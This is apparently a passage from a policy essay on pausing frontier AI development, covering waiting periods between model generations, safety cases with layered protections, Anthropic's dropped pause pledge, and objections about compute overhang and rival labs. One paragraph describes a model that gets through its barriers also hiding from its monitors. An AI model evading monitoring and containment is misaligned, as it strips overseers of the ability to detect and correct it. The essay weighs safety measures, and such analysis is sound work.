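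Such a rule would have the most effect when progress was fastest. Suppose a model needs 60 days to help build its successor. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle to 74 days, and a 90-day wait to 150. If AI cut the 60 days to 5, the cycle would still take 19 days with the shorter wait and 95 with the longer one. A 90-day wait therefore allows at most about four generations a year, however capable the models become. The exemption for safety work is the rule's weak point, because the methods of Anthropic's automated researchers could be used to improve either safety or capabilities.

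Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators since mid-October. But Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the laboratories are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If companies limit the access of evaluators they chose themselves, they will probably resist government inspectors more.

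In late September OpenAI called for developers to make a safety case before training continues. A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. Britain has required one for offshore oil installations since the 1990s, after the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. Applied to AI, the requirement works like a prohibition on continuing a single training run until the developer makes a safety case.

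A safety case for AI might rest on three layers of protection, such as the model's alignment, the monitoring and the barriers around it. If each layer fails one time in ten, independently of the others, all three fail together one time in a thousand. But a model that can get through the barriers may also know how to hide from the monitors. If those two layers always fail together, all three fail one time in a hundred. To make an honest safety case, a developer would have to examine such connections, and someone else should judge whether it has done so.

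### A pledge that did not last

Anthropic once promised more than OpenAI's safety cases would require. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it committed to pause training if its models' capabilities outran its ability to control them. It rolled back this commitment in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). In place of the old commitment, Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

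In the following months Anthropic nevertheless froze its training environments, halted tests and postponed a model. The company could tolerate these delays, so they don't show that the pledge was unnecessary. A pledge is most useful when a company would rather break it, and Anthropic dropped this one before facing that situation.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. This does not make Amodei insincere, and he agrees that nobody should rely on self-regulation alone. But a slowdown that preserves everyone's position suits the leader best, which is a reason to let somebody else set the pace.

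### Is slowing down enough?

Supporters of a ban think this discussion overlooks the main problem. Andrea Miotti objects that slower development leaves the threat of extinction in place, and the same objection applies to pauses. Greg Casar replied to Amodei's November essay by repeating his call to ban AI too powerful for people to control. A pause reduces the danger only if somebody uses the time to make the next system safer.

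Suppose that a superintelligence built now would have a 10% chance of causing disaster, and that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Six weeks of work would reduce the risk to 9.9%, and two years would reduce it to 8.1%. If the work removed half the remaining risk each year, the figures would be 9.2% and 2.5%. Miotti's objection is therefore strong against a six-week delay on either assumption. Its strength against a two-year delay depends on how quickly research reduces the risk. We can't infer that from the halts of 2026, because repairing a test environment is much easier than aligning a superintelligence.

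The opposite objection is that companies keep buying chips and researchers keep improving algorithms during a pause, so somebody can train a far stronger model as soon as it ends. If available computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled every year, a developer could train with the equivalent of about 29% more compute after a six-week pause. After a two-year pause, it could train with the equivalent of 81 times as much, a larger increase than the roughly 65-fold rise in raw compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Researchers would have no models in between to learn from.

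This is a good argument against a long pause that ends all at once while chip factories keep running, but it is weaker against other designs. Companies cannot save unused computing time, so a year without training loses a year of experiments even if the chips remain. A long pause would also make new chips a worse investment. Governments could raise the permitted limit in steps when the pause ended, or restrict the chips as well. Amodei's waiting period avoids most of the problem, since it adds many short delays in which researchers can study each model before the next. The 2026 pauses were too brief to test the argument.

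Rivals can also catch up during a pause. Google released four versions of its Gemini 4 model between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, while Anthropic was preparing to wait until January. In August, rivals had less chance to catch up because the same alarms had led OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back at about the same time, without any agreement.

Amodei calls the six-week delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Six weeks is between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead. The extra year or two he wants would use up the whole lead, unless China also slowed down or American chip controls held it back. He relies on the controls and hopes for an agreement, but both governments have so far refused to slow down. Mowshowitz thinks the American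 lead is larger than Amodei does, and that the objection about China is manageable. He would like Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if everyone took part. In November Amodei wrote only that pausing was "both infeasible and undesirable", and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

Amodei's old question about what to do with the time still applies to longer pauses. In August and September the companies had a list of faults to repair, and they restarted once they judged them repaired. For the extra year or two, Amodei proposes better alignment, more thorough testing, more careful operations and more work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. These are sensible subjects for research, but this list sets no standard for when the results are good enough to continue. Without such a standard, a company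 under commercial pressure could declare the time well spent whenever it wanted to restart.
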